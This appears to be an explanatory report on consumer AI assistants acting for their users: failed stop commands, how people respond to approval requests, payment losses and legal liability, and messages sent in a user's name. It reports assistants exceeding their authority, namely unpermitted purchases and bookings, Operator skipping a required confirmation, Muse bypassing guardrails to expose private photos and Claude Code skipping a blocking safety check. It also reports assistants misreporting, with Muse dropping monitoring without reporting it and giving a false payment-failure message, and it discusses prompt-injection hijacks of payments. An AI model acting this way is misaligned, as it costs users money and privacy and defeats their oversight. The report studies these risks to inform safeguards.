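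Yue's messages probably failed because of their wording. OpenClaw aborts a task when the user sends a message containing only a recognised stop phrase, according to OpenClaw's *FAQ*. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier phrases were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of her messages matched, though "stop" alone might have worked. The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that "do not do that" now works too. The list now covers all three of her orders, probably not by coincidence.

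Yan (2026) uses the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. Yue's request to wait existed only in the conversation, so it was lost when the software shortened that conversation. OpenClaw also has settings that require confirmation for chosen types of action, and TechRadar recommends turning them on for deletions, outgoing messages and payments. Software outside the model can enforce these settings even if the model has lost the user's instructions. An emergency stop should also be enforced outside the model, so that a frightened user doesn't have to guess the right phrase.

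### Faults that Meta's staff found in Muse

Meta employees were still reporting faults in Muse the week it launched in the United States, according to internal posts seen by Reuters, whose report appeared in Khaleej Times. One post said that Muse, when asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

Anthropic logged a similar case in which a safety check blocked a software release and Claude Code retried with an option that skipped the check. In both cases, the assistant treated a protection as an obstacle to finishing the job. Training an assistant to be persistent may make this worse, though persistence also makes it good at chasing refunds.

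Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Without an error message, a user may not know to take over until the tickets have sold out.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that he kept having to log back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

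The posts don't show how common these faults were among all the tasks that staff gave Muse. Meta didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the specific incidents, so it's unclear whether the company fixed the faults before the public could use the product.

### The swimsuit bought with store credit

Annica Benning, the Instinct user whose assistant booked an unwanted dinner, also received an unwanted bikini. She had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct for alternatives from the same website. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She told the Journal that she never approved it, but the shop emailed to confirm the purchase. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped to return it.

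Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for credit card purchases, and this purchase used store credit. Mint includes no account from Instinct's maker, so she may be wrong about the cause. If she is right, the approval rule worked as designed, but its designers were wrong to tie it to a payment method, because she cared about whether the assistant bought something.

A rule like this could fail to cover other ways of spending, such as gift cards, loyalty points or a free trial that later turns into a subscription. A better rule would apply whenever the assistant places an order or commits the user to pay, whatever the payment method. Meta's requirement that users approve every purchase is closer to this, but it still depends on Muse recognising each purchase as a purchase.

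Recognising banned actions is difficult. Yan built software in which a language model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, then simulated a user who had banned each kind of action in turn. The software failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Yan concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A signed mandate would have avoided this guesswork, provided the shop also required one for store credit.

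### Ordinary error on a simulated phone

In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) measured how well assistants handle personal tasks. They built 26 apps for a simulated iPhone and filled them with the records of an invented person, Jordan Avery. The records match across apps, so a takeaway order also appears as a bank charge and an emailed receipt.

The benchmark has 133 tasks. Of these, 27 use a single app and 60 require the assistant to carry information between two and eight apps. The other 46 require it to work out something about Jordan that no app shows directly, such as Jordan's most common taxi route, and often to act on it. The model had up to 50 steps per task. A second model judged each attempt, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 89 per cent of a sample of 128.

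Jang and colleagues ran the tasks in two ways. In one, the model received only screenshots, as an assistant on a real iPhone would. In the other, it also received a list of the buttons and labels on the screen, taken from Apple's developer tools.

| Type of task | Best pass rate from screenshots | Best pass rate with the extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| One app | 78% | 93% |
| Several apps | 20% | 37% |
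| Working out facts about the user | 22% | 54% |
| All tasks | 29% | 52% |

Most of these failures would have been more annoying than harmful to Jordan. In 51 per cent of the failures of the five leading models with the extra labels, the model ran out of steps. In 26 per cent it gave up early, and in the remaining 23 per cent it stopped after doing most of the work. This last group could cause more trouble than the others, because a user could easily mistake a nearly complete job for a complete one.

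With the extra labels, Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 9 of the 44 tasks that involved Jordan's messaging app, compared with 13 of the 22 that involved the bank. Most tasks used several apps, so messaging didn't always cause the failure, but Jang and colleagues say that many tasks required the model to find one exact conversation. An assistant that picks the wrong conversation could send a private message to the wrong person.

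Assistants on sale in late 2026 would probably have higher overall pass rates than those tested. Developers have released stronger models since the test, and products such as Muse connect directly to many services instead of tapping buttons on a screen. When Jang and colleagues gave a small open model direct tools for each app, its pass rate rose from 13 to 25 per cent. The gap between simple and complicated tasks may last longer, and people are most likely to hand over the complicated ones.

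### How people respond to approval requests

Yan has the most relevant evidence on approvals, because the study used everyday tasks and excluded people who work in software. In August 2026, 113 Americans supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them.

One group of participants decided whether to allow each action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and saw a request only when their rule was "ask".

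| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people who had written "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
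| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Many people would be glad of the airport call, so including it makes the first group look more careless than it was. The group blocked about 68 per cent of the other unrequested actions. Even so, roughly a third of the group agreed to let the assistant permanently delete a file that nobody had asked it to touch.

The people who wrote rules did worse, blocking only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions overall. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan's data don't show why, but they may have felt that the rules already protected them. Participants in all the groups reported a strong sense of control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is a poor guide to how well it works.

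In a third group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and asked people about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, no better than the group that judged all 18. The result does not support Meta's argument for asking less often, though a session of about 11 minutes was probably too short to tire anyone.

Most evidence on longer use comes from coding tools. Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about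 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose savings were at stake. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which is what one would expect if people stop reading.

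Many programmers turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Of 290 reports of AI tools mishandling files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 to automatic approval and 31 to approval requests that didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

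For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Practitioners' scrutiny varied with their trust in the tool, the importance of the task and how much time they had. The researchers warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only show that the user is tired. An assistant that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask less and less often, at the time when the user was least able to notice a mistake.

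The gap between Yan's 59.6 per cent and Anthropic's 13.6 per cent has at least two likely causes. Yan described each action in plain language, while programmers often have to interpret a command. Yan's participants also had good reason to stay alert, because they met more than one unrequested action for every three requests, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. A personal assistant can describe its actions as clearly as Yan did, but its serious mistakes should be rare, as in Anthropic's test, so its users might perform somewhere between the two groups.

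Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. It did slightly worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic found that when the check missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly taken something the user had said as consent. In October, the company announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps, but the published safety data come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check can judge a hotel booking or an email to a landlord.

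### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows why the share of errors that users catch matters so much. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions a day, gets 1 per cent of them wrong and asks for approval every time, and its user catches 90 per cent of the errors. Over a year, that gives

40 × 365 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 15 uncaught errors

The assistant makes 146 errors, and the user stops about 131 of them. That number drops quickly if the user is less attentive.

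| Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|
| 90% (illustrative) | 15 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants, asked about everything) | 59 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's coding testers) | 126 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 or more requests) | 139 |

Most of these errors would be small, like a calendar entry with the wrong room. But the user has to read 14,600 requests a year to get even this much protection, and few people would keep reading them carefully.

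### Approvals for rare, large actions

Approvals look more useful if the assistant asks for them only on the actions that are hardest to undo. Suppose it asks about one action a day and still gets 1 per cent of those wrong. It would then propose three or four serious errors a year, and a user who caught 90 per cent of them would miss one roughly every three years. The assistant would also make about 142 errors a year that nobody reviewed, so this arrangement makes sense only if the user can easily reverse them. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo afterwards.

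Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans but only 3 per cent of single actions, which is some evidence that people take bigger decisions more seriously. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign of closer scrutiny, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

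Asking users for approval less often is unlikely to be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to show the effect of the action, such as the total price, the recipient and whether the user can reverse it. The timing of requests may matter as well. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. An early check could stop an assistant before it builds more steps on a wrong guess, but the preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

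Makers could measure how often users catch errors by running a trial with users who agree to take part. The assistant would occasionally show a request with a deliberate error, such as the wrong hotel dates, and would cancel the action whatever the user tapped. The maker could then compare people who receive two requests a week with people who receive 40 a day, and small purchases with large ones. It would also need to ask a random sample of users about finished tasks, to count errors that never produced a working approval step, like the swimsuit. Approval rates can't replace such a trial, because a rate of 97 per cent could come from careful users with an excellent assistant or from people who tap "Allow" without looking. A low catch rate among people who see only two requests a week would be the most damaging result for the makers, since cutting the number of requests further would be unlikely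 to help.

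## How payments go wrong and who bears the loss

A user who misses an assistant's mistake at the approval step may still get her money back, depending on how the assistant paid, whether the seller will undo the sale and whether the law treats the payment as one she authorized. Regulators wrote most of the American rules with thieves and careless relatives in mind, so the rules don't fit assistants well.

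### How an assistant loses money

The simplest loss is a purchase the user didn't want. In 2025, Amanda Williamson, an AI director at Deloitte New Zealand, asked Perplexity's assistant to order the ingredients for a pavlova. She expected to see the final order first, but the assistant tried to pay with the card saved in her supermarket account, NZ Herald reported. The payment failed only because the card had expired. The same article cites OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which asked for confirmation in 91 per cent of the cases that required it.

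An assistant can also pay twice, pay the wrong person or agree to a bad price. Muse once offered a buyer a price $100 below the seller's minimum, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, which cites the Associated Press. Meta acknowledged the mistake.

A mistaken subscription leads to repeated charges. If an assistant accepts a free trial to get a discount and nobody cancels it, a $15 monthly charge adds up to $180 over a year, and each payment is small enough to overlook. An American bank must stop a recurring debit if the customer gives it three business days' notice, but the customer has to spot the charge first.

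A fraudulent seller may find an assistant easier to fool than a person, especially if the assistant is looking for the lowest price. Lenders including NatWest and Bank of America warned about this in September 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports their fear that assistants will type card details straight into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Suppose a fake shop offers a $400 camera with 5 per cent off for paying by bank transfer. An assistant told to find the best deal might take the $20 discount and so lose its user her best chance of recovering the $380 she paid.

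Trades are hard to undo because each one involves another party. If an assistant misreads "sell some of my shares" and sells $20,000 worth, and the price rises 5 per cent before the user notices, she has to pay $1,000 more to buy them back. The broker carried out the order correctly, so it has no obvious reason to compensate her.

### What each payment method lets a user recover

| Payment method | Who can give the money back | Main weakness |
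|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute | The issuer may decide that the user authorised the purchase |
| Debit card | The seller, or the bank after a dispute | The money leaves the user's account at once |
| Bank transfer | The recipient, or the bank in some cases of fraud | The recipient may already have moved the money |
| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | No bank or card company can reverse the transfer |

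With a credit card, the user is disputing a bill, so she doesn't have to wait to get her own savings back. American law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, and card networks promise "zero liability" under certain conditions. If a seller refuses to resolve a problem such as missing goods, she can also raise her complaint against the card issuer, according to *Comment for 1026.12*, a commentary on federal credit card rules by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

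A debit card user has to act faster. If her card is lost or stolen and a thief uses it, she can lose up to $50 when she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 when she takes longer. If an unauthorised payment appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after that. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* therefore describes the maximum liability as unlimited. Under the commentary to CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, carelessness alone, such as writing her PIN on the card, doesn't raise these amounts.

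The debit card limits also apply to ordinary electronic transfers from a consumer's account, but wire transfers fall under state law. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a wire she never authorised, according to Goodwin. An assistant that can pass the bank's security check can therefore lose the customer more money by wire than by card.

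A network of computers records each cryptocurrency payment, and no company can cancel it. If the sender can find out who the recipient is, she can ask for the money back or go to court.

### Documented losses

In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI assistant that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. In under ten minutes, it bought a dozen and paid for delivery, for a total of $31.43. Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, and Operator skipped the confirmation that OpenAI said it required before purchases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. The entry is based on Fowler's article, but OpenAI acknowledged the failure, which makes this one of the best-supported cases.

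A much larger loss happened in February 2026, though its size depends on how one values it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, used OpenClaw to build a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde and gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency, with the goal of making a million dollars. Strangers soon created a token named after the bot and gave its wallet 5 per cent of the supply, as SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts. The bot began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help.

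One user told the bot that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed money for treatment. The bot tried to send about $300 worth of tokens but sent its entire holding of about 53 million. SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000 and ForkLog, another cryptocurrency site, at about $250,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000, between 9 and 16 per cent of the reported value, because there weren't enough buyers for so many at the quoted price. Pash might have done no better if he had sold them in a hurry himself.

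Pash said the bot had crashed when a tool's name exceeded a character limit. After he restarted it, the bot still had its long-term notes but had lost the information that it owned the 53 million tokens. It bought a small number, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for its new purchase and sent it all. A spending limit in the wallet would have blocked the transfer despite the bot's error.

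Public records are good evidence that the transfer took place, but the evidence that it was an accident is weaker, because the explanation comes from Pash and some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention raised the token's price, and trading fees reportedly brought the bot's wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Both reports come from specialist cryptocurrency outlets. The case shows how an assistant can lose track of what is in its wallet, but it's a poor guide to what an ordinary shopper might lose.

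The clearest reports of losses since September 2026 come from Meta staff. One employee wrote that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others said it had made up prices for products they bought, "costing them real money", according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Meta called the examples Reuters raised "isolated incidents". The staff had little reason to invent them, so some money was probably lost, but the report doesn't include the amounts or any information about refunds.

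The headline of The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* suggests that another loss was narrowly avoided. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), the reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse told him the payment had failed, but his card had been charged, and Muse had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved him a further $408 plus taxes and fees. Le Fil IA's article is an AI-written summary that no person checked before publication, so these details are less reliable than the fact that Muse nearly cost him money.

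Other reports of unauthorised purchases also lack details that a reader could check. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises*, another AI-generated entry, describes unauthorised credit card purchases by assistants such as OpenClaw without identifying a buyer, seller or amount. Such reports may be true, but they shouldn't count as confirmed losses. The October reports of assistants accessing bank accounts don't add to the total either, because none identified a confirmed loss.

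Confirmed consumer losses are few and small for a technology with millions of users, but they are probably undercounted. A user who returns an unwanted parcel has no reason to report the purchase, and a bank that refunds a customer may record the case as an ordinary dispute.

### How US law defines an unauthorised payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and most electronic payments from consumer bank accounts. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

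The regulation makes an exception that matters for assistants. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave her "access device" (a card, code or other way into the account) to the person who made the transfer. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who has permission to make transfers and goes beyond it. The consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account.

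It is unclear who counts as the "person" when an assistant makes a payment. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the assistant is a tool and the user made the transfer herself, or that the assistant's maker is the person and the user gave the maker her access device. The user bears the loss under either argument, which helps explain why Goodwin considers the dispute between customers and banks largely settled.

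The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cover credit cards. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers steps that reasonably go with that permission, such as paying for delivery when the cardholder asked for groceries. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads a seller to reasonably believe that someone may act for her.

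State law decides whether such authority exists, so the answer could vary by state. As of October 2025, American courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

After a hijacking, a consumer would probably have a stronger claim under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, than under Regulation E. Regulation E's commentary protects a consumer if a criminal obtained her access device, such as a card or password, through fraud. In a typical prompt injection, the criminal never obtains the device but tricks the assistant into using it, and a bank could say that the customer gave the assistant that access herself. Regulation Z's commentary also covers cases where a criminal "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits a hijacking much better.

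### An assistant told to compare prices spends $400

Suppose a user asks her assistant to compare prices for a pushchair. It finds the lowest price, $400, and buys the pushchair from a shop where she has an account and a saved card. She notices the purchase the next morning.

If the saved card is a debit card, the bank will probably say that she gave the assistant access and must pay. Her best reply is that the commentary describes someone to whom the consumer has given both access and authority to make transfers, and she gave the assistant authority only to look. She could also argue that she gave it a login for the shop, not her card. These arguments are reasonable, but the exception itself mentions only the access device, and the definition of that term is broad enough to include other means of access that a consumer can use to start a payment.

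If the card is a credit card, she can argue that the assistant had no actual authority because she never asked it to buy anything. A request to compare prices probably doesn't imply authority to spend $400, unless she had let the assistant complete similar purchases before. The dispute would then depend on apparent authority. If the shop knew an assistant was ordering and had accepted its orders in the past, the shop has a good case. If the shop thought she was ordering the pushchair herself, apparent authority is hard to apply, because the shop wasn't relying on anyone's authority to act for her. A court might still hold her responsible for the purchase because she shared the login.

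If the cardholder successfully argues that the online purchase was unauthorized, she should owe nothing. Under the CFPB's credit card commentary, she isn't liable for even the usual maximum of $50 when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the details printed on the card.

Before charging her, the card issuer must carry out a reasonable investigation. The commentary suggests comparing the purchase with her usual spending and checking where the goods went. These checks help identify thieves, but here they would count against her, because the assistant used her regular shop and sent the pushchair to her home. Her strongest evidence is the message in which she asked only for a comparison, so she would be wise to save it before the conversation is deleted or shortened.

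She also needs to avoid benefiting from the purchase, for example by unpacking the pushchair and using it for a week. She should ask the shop to cancel the order, refuse delivery or return the pushchair unused. If she paid by credit card, she may then be able to dispute the purchase because she didn't accept it, and Goodwin says the seller bears that loss in practice.

| What happened before the purchase | Debit card | Credit card |
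|---|---|---|
| She had let the assistant buy things, and it ignored today's instruction | She probably pays | She probably pays, unless she can return or refuse the goods |
| She had never let it buy anything | Unclear, but the bank has the stronger text | Unclear, and state law on authority decides |
| A hidden instruction on a web page caused the purchase | Disputed | She has a stronger claim |
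| She had told the bank or card issuer that the assistant could no longer pay | The bank probably pays | The issuer probably pays |

The last row describes a simple precaution. A user who finds that her assistant has made a wrong payment should disconnect the assistant and also tell her bank in writing that it no longer has permission to make payments. She then has a much better claim if the assistant, or someone using a copied login, makes another payment.

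### Card disputes, bank terms and purchase protection

Under card networks' own dispute rules, the card issuer usually refunds the customer first, then reclaims the money through the seller's bank, which is called a chargeback. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the seller can avoid the loss by proving that the customer properly authorised the purchase. A signed mandate would be useful evidence, but many purchases by assistants won't have one.

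Visa told NZ Herald in 2025 that its existing rules apply to purchases by assistants. An order must show that the cardholder authorised it, but saving payment details and enrolling in an AI service "may be considered consent for future purchases". On that reading, the pushchair buyer could have consented weeks before she asked her question. Visa added that its zero-liability policy still covers unauthorised payments, but this does not settle whether a purchase against the user's instructions counts as unauthorised.

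Banks have tried to settle who bears the loss in their contracts. Wells Fargo and Citi make customers bear the cost of an assistant's mistakes (The Blaze, 2026), while JPMorgan bars customers from sharing their passwords. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that customers who share a password with an assistant are highly unlikely to get their money back if it does something wrong.

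The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits these terms. Consumers can't waive its protections, so a bank can't use a contract to make a customer pay for a transfer that the law treats as unauthorised. When a customer shares a password and the assistant misunderstands her, the terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already provides. But a clause that makes her pay for every loss may be unenforceable if a criminal hijacks the assistant.

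Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider with protection against incorrect purchases by AI. If so, the pushchair buyer might get her $400 back without arguing about authority. But Kiplinger mentions no limits or conditions, so users would need to check which assistants and mistakes qualify before relying on the protection.

Stripe's Link wallet offers purchase protection too, and its single-use card numbers help with unwanted subscriptions. But a wallet can complicate a dispute, because the user's bank may see a payment to the wallet company rather than to the shop.

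### Authorised payments in the UK and EU

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she and her bank had agreed. Otherwise the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove she consented. Britain took these rules from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which is almost the same.

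This looks better for the pushchair buyer than Regulation E does, because she consented to a comparison, not a payment. But the bank can refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and it might argue that giving an assistant a banking password is grossly negligent. If she tapped "Allow" on the order or confirmed it in her banking app, she consented to the payment, even if the assistant had chosen the wrong model.

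She may be able to cancel the purchase instead of arguing with the bank. Consumers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason, so the mistake might cost her only the return postage. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or accommodation on fixed dates. Someone in Fowler's position would have had to keep the eggs, and the Meta employee's Airbnb booking would have stayed non-refundable.

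Section 75 also protects British buyers on credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, by making the card company share responsibility if the seller breaks the contract. The consumer group Which? says nobody yet knows whether Section 75 and chargeback protections apply to purchases made through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Section 75 may not apply because it depends on a direct link between the buyer, the card company and the seller, which paying through a digital wallet can break. Even if it applies, it wouldn't protect a buyer whose assistant ordered the wrong item if the shop delivered that item correctly.

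Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. If the fraudster deceives only the customer's AI assistant, the bank might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the customer herself wasn't deceived, or that she should have supervised the assistant more carefully.

Britain has tested a safer way for assistants to pay from a bank account. In November 2026, an assistant bought pizzas from Papa John's in a trial supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The payment ran through Lloyds Bank and the payments firm TrueLayer, under a mandate that capped spending per transaction and per month. TrueLayer's Simoneschi reportedly said existing buyer protection would apply if the assistant ordered the wrong product. However, this was an easy case because the order was simple and both the bank and the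 seller were willing.

British users may also have a better claim against Meta than Americans do. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compared the two countries' terms and found that Meta would be responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US. After talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, Meta changed Muse's British terms to promise "reasonable skill and care", Media Drum World reports, citing WIRED. The terms still warn that Muse may not complete actions as intended, and a user who sued would have to show that a careful company would have prevented the error.

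### Who should bear the loss

The case for making users bear the loss is that they chose the assistant, decided what it could access and benefit when it works. They are also the only people who know what they wanted. If sellers or banks had to refund every purchase a user called a mistake, some people would change their minds about an order and blame the assistant. Goodwin warns sellers to expect this kind of buyer's remorse.

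Kiplinger compares using an assistant to giving someone else a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the cardholder's bank still treats the purchase as authorised. The comparison is fair to the bank, but a cardholder can ask a careless friend to repay her, while an assistant has no money of its own. If the user bears the loss whenever the bank is not at fault, she is worse off than if she had trusted a person. The company that made the assistant is the closest equivalent to a friend who could repay her.

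Banks could absorb losses more easily than individuals, and Regulation E's limits on customers' liability already give them a reason to invest in catching thieves. But a bank can spot a payment to an unfamiliar country far more easily than an assistant's purchase of the wrong pushchair, because it doesn't know what the customer asked for. If banks had to cover losses from these misunderstandings, they would have a strong reason to block assistants completely, as some already do.

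Sellers can often undo the mistake most cheaply, since a shop can resell an unopened pushchair for nearly full price, but a hotel can't resell last night's room. A small shop also can't inspect its customers' conversations with their assistants. Payment processors can fine or drop sellers that have too many chargebacks. Large sellers can negotiate contracts that pass the risk to the assistant's maker, but Goodwin thinks small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. Sellers can also turn assistants away. Amazon and Kohl's block outside assistants, and United Airlines stopped unauthorised ones from booking flights before Christmas, according to The Blaze.

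The maker is best able to prevent the error because it writes the approval rules, keeps the user's instructions and can see when the same mistake affects thousands of people. A $400 refund to one user is small for a company of Meta's size, but the prospect of many would give it a reason to fix the problem. Zuckerberg argues that companies already have enough incentive to build safe products because they want to keep users' trust and avoid legal risk. But Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, and the legal incentive weakens as those terms shift more risk to users.

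Makers can reply that nobody could sell a cheap or free assistant if they had to guarantee every purchase. They would require approval for everything, refuse expensive tasks or charge extra for the guarantee. Meta could also survive full liability more easily than a small competitor could, and full liability wouldn't help someone who runs free software such as OpenClaw on her own laptop, because there may be no company to compensate her.

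These arguments support dividing losses according to what went wrong. If an assistant breaks a clear instruction, as Operator did when it bought the eggs, its maker should pay, because the user could have done little more to prevent it. If the user asked for "a good pushchair" and dislikes the colour, she should pay or use the shop's ordinary returns policy. A seller that sends fakes should refund the buyer, whether the user or the assistant placed the order. Cases between these are harder, such as when an inattentive user approves a clear description of the wrong item.

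### Rulings and rules that could settle it

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could remove much of the doubt by adding two examples to its commentary on Regulation E, beside the existing one about relatives and co-workers. One would state whether connecting a card to an assistant counts as giving it an access device, and the other whether a payment caused by a hidden instruction counts as fraud. Without these examples, courts will have to decide, starting with whether a purchase made against the user's express instructions falls within an assistant's apparent authority.

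Neither step would settle a dispute between a user and the assistant's maker, because the two payment laws mainly divide losses between customers and financial institutions. Goodwin expects these disputes to depend on contracts and on older legal principles about agents, applied case by case. An important question for courts would be whether a company can advertise an assistant as able to shop for people and then use its terms to disclaim responsibility for bad purchases.

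Card networks could act sooner than courts. Visa and Mastercard could create a separate dispute category for assistants' mistakes and charge the loss to the maker when the maker's records show that the assistant broke the user's instruction. Visa already requires these makers to register and keep records, so it knows whom to charge. Sellers would then have less reason to block assistants, though makers might pass the cost on to users.

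In Britain, regulators may decide who bears these losses. The CMA (2026) has said that consumer law applies to personal assistants and that their terms must be fair, so it could challenge a term that leaves users with every loss. The FCA says a company's obligations depend on what its assistant does, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). If the FCA decided that an assistant's maker was providing a regulated payment service, the maker could owe users some of the duties that banks do. A decision on Section 75 would matter to more people, because it would settle whether credit card purchases over £100 are still protected when made through an assistant.

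## What happens when an assistant writes in its user's name

Unlike a payment, which a bank can refund, a message cannot be undone once someone has read it. The sender can only apologise or explain, and the recipient may not believe the explanation.

A message from a person's account carries that person's credibility. People read a text from their sister less warily than an email from a stranger. If the sister's assistant wrote the text, it still appears under her name, but she may not have chosen the words or even known about them. The recipient usually has no way to tell, especially if the assistant has learned her style from years of her messages.

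This can go wrong in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| Situation | What the user wanted | What the recipient wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed drafting | The message, more or less as sent | That the user wrote it personally |
| Unwanted message | No message, or a different one | That the user meant to send it |
| Private information sent to the wrong people | To share it with someone else, or with nobody | Often nothing, because the information is true |
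| Impersonation after a hijacking | Nothing | That the request comes from the user |

### Drafting that the recipient doesn't know about

The paintball party that Muse organised for Shalini Dinesh's son is a mild example of an assistant writing for its user. Muse texted the parents to explain what the children should wear, and looked for restaurants that could cater for the guests' allergies. It did worse with the replies, because it recognised only a clear yes or no. Dinesh told the Journal that it was "looking for exact keywords", so "Oh great, see you there" didn't register, according to Mint.

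Dinesh corrected the guest list, and Mint mentions no complaint from a parent. If he hadn't corrected it, a boy might have had no place at the party, and his parents would have blamed her. Few parents would mind that a machine had written the note about clothing, but more might mind if it had written a condolence letter.

### How people judge a sender who used AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback, or a stranger applying to be a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had generated all the emails, but participants received different information about who wrote them. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, with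 zero as the average.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
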